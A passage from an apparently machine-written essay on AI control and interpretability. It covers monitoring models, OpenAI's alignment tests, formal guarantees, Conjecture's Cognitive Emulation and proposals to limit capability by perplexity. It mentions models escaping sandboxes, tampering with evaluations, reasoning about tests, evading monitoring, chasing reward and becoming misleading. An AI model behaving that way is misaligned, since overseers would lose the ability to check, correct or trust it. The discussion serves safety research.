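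Each assistant has to be trustworthy, however, and small failures add up. Suppose that people use each generation of models to interpret the next, and that each step preserves their understanding with a probability of 95%. The chance that it survives ten steps is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

These figures are invented, and real failures would not be independent. Assistants from the same family as the model they examine may share its blind spots, which would make the chain less reliable than calculated.

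Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defends a narrower use. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan accepts that stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down. But he thinks developers can still catch particular offences, such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if they strengthen independent monitoring models in proportion. Catching an offence is easier than explaining the thinking behind it.

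OpenAI already has AI agents try to provoke its models into misbehaving, as *How we measure alignment* describes. This tests behaviour without interpreting the models, but it is still useful, because models that did better on one set of OpenAI's tests also tended to behave better in real use. In the same study, models with high rates of "metagaming", which means reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's researchers had reason to expect the opposite, and the scores alone could not explain the result. They suspect that it depends on what a model thinks the test is for, but to confirm that, they would need some way to find out what the model thinks.

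### Guarantees that a machine can check

People can rely on a proof before they understand it, and some researchers want AI systems to supply such proofs about their own actions.

Suppose an AI system plans the switching for an electricity grid. With each plan, it produces a proof that no line will carry more than its rated load as long as demand stays within 10% of the forecast. A small program checks the proof, and the operators carry out the plan only if the proof passes. They don't need to know how the system found the plan, so it doesn't matter whether the system uses human concepts.

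However, the proof is about a mathematical description of the grid, and the real grid can differ from it. Demand might exceed the forecast by 15%, or a tree might fall on a line. Someone also has to choose what to prove. Mathematicians could compare the Riemann proof with a definition already in their library, but nobody has a formal definition of "this plan will not hurt anyone".

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, organises its Safeguarded AI programme largely around these gaps. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* begins with the question of which systems and behaviours people can model formally. Other strands cover storing and analysing formal documents, helping people and AI systems write and review them together, and keeping the results governable. The proposed applications include software verification, hardware security and computer control of physical machinery.

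Engineers in those fields already write precise specifications, so the guarantees would be most useful there. They would be least useful for a general assistant, whose users rarely know in advance what they want to rule out. People would still have to understand the statement that the model proved, even if they didn't have to understand the model itself, and for a complicated system that statement could run to many pages.

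### Cognitive Emulation

Developers could avoid divergence by building only systems that reason as people do. Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, made this its main research direction in February 2023. Its *Cognitive Emulation* sets the goal of building systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess."

Conjecture wanted to reproduce the steps of human thought, whatever code or network performed each one, rather than copy brains neuron by neuron. Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 would fail this standard because Claude does not carry the 1 the way a person would.

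Conjecture calls any computation that works for reasons nobody understands "Magic". It accepted that some Magic would be necessary, and that much of human intuition qualifies too, but wanted developers to use as little of it as possible and record where they used it. For example, to review a contract, such a system might list the parties, extract each obligation and compare it with a checklist. A language model might handle the extraction, and people would know to watch that step. As a test, Conjecture proposed that an organisation's behaviour should not change drastically if these systems replaced its human staff.

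Conjecture hoped that people could then predict the limits of a system's abilities and keep them within the human range, which laws and institutions have long dealt with. It presented these bounded systems as a way to help researchers find a full solution to alignment, not as the solution itself.

Commenters on the proposal doubted that it could compete. Conjecture conceded that its approach was slower, and compared it to Deep Blue, which took a great deal of custom human work, and the competing approach to AlphaZero, which is simpler and far stronger. One commenter thought the project would have needed to start seven years earlier. Another replied that a second team began sequencing the human genome almost seven years after the first, using a different technology, and both finished at about the same time. Several asked for a concrete research path, which was hard to judge because the company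 was withholding most technical details to avoid helping others build more powerful AI.

The reasoning about limits also has a gap, because a system may exceed human ability even if each of its steps does not. A thousand copies of a competent programmer, working day and night at a hundred times human speed, would exceed the range of ability that laws were written for. To limit the system, Conjecture would have to limit its speed and scale as well as its style of thought.

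Conjecture kept pursuing the idea for at least two more years. Conjecture (2024) announced that the company was "all in on CoEm", short for Cognitive Emulation, and was breaking cognitive tasks into basic building blocks. Conjecture's *Tactics* describes the resulting product, a programming tool that lets users review every step of an automated process, and calls it the foundation of Cognitive Emulation. In June 2026, Conjecture's *Our Story* still called the approach the company's roadmap, though the newest article listed there was from December 2024.

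Leahy stepped down as chief executive in 2026 and is now US director of the campaign group ControlAI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. ControlAI wants an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. Leahy's move illustrates a weakness of Cognitive Emulation, though it doesn't show that the strategy failed. A company that builds only bounded systems does nothing to stop its rivals from building unbounded ones.

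### Limits on how far AI exceeds people

A shared limit would address that weakness. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed one in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people may be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They propose limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman want the criteria for the first one to focus on monitorability.

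Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports OpenAI's results as average loss per token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of written reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

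That uncertainty is the main argument for using loss. A benchmark covers abilities that somebody thought to test, whereas loss has kept falling as unforeseen abilities appeared. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor models well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as having a successor to monitoring written reasoning.

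Kaplan replied on December 4. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but objects to loss as the basis for a limit. It describes a model after pretraining and takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家 gives the figures that Kaplan compared for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

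| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure once it matters. If they could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase points or pursue the wrong goals. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another worry from Anthropic's reply, that labs could spend the pause finding better ways to train models and be ready to advance quickly once the limit rose.

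Pachocki had already conceded several weaknesses, including that the measure misses gains from written reasoning. Comparing companies is also difficult, because OpenAI's published figures measure how well its models predict the company's own internal code, which no rival can use as a test. A public test set would fix this, but developers could then train on it. A small difference in how two companies measure loss could also decide which of them had to stop, since the next window Pachocki expects to matter is only 0.06 to 0.08 below the loss of the model that transformed mathematics.

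The scale also has no human reference point, although OpenAI wants limits relative to people. People don't practise guessing the next token, so a person's score would be a poor measure of their intelligence.

OpenAI replies that it would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that perplexity misses at least half the picture but still finds it highly useful. It may suit the first threshold better than Kaplan's comparison suggests. Because lower perplexity goes with better unwritten reasoning, developers could treat falling perplexity as a warning that written reasoning is about to become less informative, even when perplexity is a poor guide to overall ability.

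Kaplan would combine several measures:

- benchmarks of finished models;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- records of how much AI is speeding up AI research;
- outside auditors who work inside the companies;
- a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

This is harder to game than a single number, but it is also harder to turn into a rule that every company would interpret the same way.

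Any limit also has to deal with rivals who ignore it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely and learn from American models. Slower American progress would therefore slow Chinese progress too. The analysis concludes that if the United States restricted computing power or automated research, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. This makes a temporary limit easier to defend. A limit that lasted for years would need other countries to agree. Pachocki has already called for auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce mandatory safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

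### When a method that will fail is still worth building

Supporters of limits sometimes regard readable design as wasted effort, because it will stop working when models diverge from human concepts. A simple calculation shows when that follows. Suppose a design method costs $C$ to develop. It yields value $A$ before divergence and a further $B$ afterwards if it still works, and it fails after divergence with probability $d$. It is worth pursuing when

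$$A + (1 - d)B > C$$

Suppose that, in millions of dollars, $C = 10$, $A = 12$ and $B = 50$. If the method is certain to fail later, then $d = 1$ and the left side is 12, which still exceeds the cost. Certain failure makes the method not worth pursuing only when the early benefits don't cover the cost. If $A$ were 4 instead, the method would be worth pursuing only if $d$ were below 0.88.

The formula leaves out false confidence. A method that fails without anyone noticing can be worse than none, because people deploy a system they would otherwise have held back. Let $F$ be the harm this causes and $q$ the chance that people miss the failure. Money also has other uses, so let $V$ be the net value of the best alternative project. The condition becomes

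$$A + (1 - d)B - dqF - C > V$$

With $A = 12$, $d = 0.9$ and $F = 40$, the left side depends heavily on $q$:

| Chance that people miss the failure | Net value |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 |
| 10% | 3.4 |
| 50% | −11.0 |

The method does more harm than good once that chance exceeds about 19%. If the same money could produce a net value of 5 elsewhere, even a 10% chance is too high.

An expected failure is less dangerous than a surprise, since nobody will rely on a method they know to be broken. But people can be sure a method will eventually fail without knowing when. The value of $q$ would be high in cases like ARC's reporter, which could change from honest to misleading as models grow, with no sign of the change in its training score.

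Two people can agree about a method and disagree about funding it because they assign different values to the other term, $V$. Someone who thinks an international limit is achievable will set $V$ high. The money is only partly interchangeable, because an investor in Guide Labs would probably not have paid for a treaty campaign instead. Skilled researchers are more of a constraint, since an expert in neural networks could work on either sparse circuits or formal guarantees.

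### Work that both positions support

Anything that lowers $q$ helps both sides, because engineers need to know where their methods stop working in order to repair them, and pessimists need to know in order to argue for a halt. Researchers could find out by repeating the auditing game on each new generation of models, with the same kinds of planted fault. A falling success rate would show that the tools were becoming less effective before anyone relied on them for a real decision.

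Both sides also have reason to protect written reasoning while it remains informative, by measuring monitorability before each release and training models to be easier to monitor. OpenAI's proposal connects the two programmes, because its limit would hold until somebody built a successor to monitoring written reasoning, and building that successor is an engineering goal.

Outside access to the companies' strongest models also matters to both positions. Auditors of the kind Kaplan suggests could test them for divergence and publish the results without favouring the companies or their critics.

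The work is also urgent on either view, because models may not always cooperate with researchers as they mostly do now. The two sides would disagree about what to do if the tools failed their tests. Engineers could call for more money and better designs, and many would want to keep training larger models in the meantime. Pessimists would want to stop the training until the tools had caught up.
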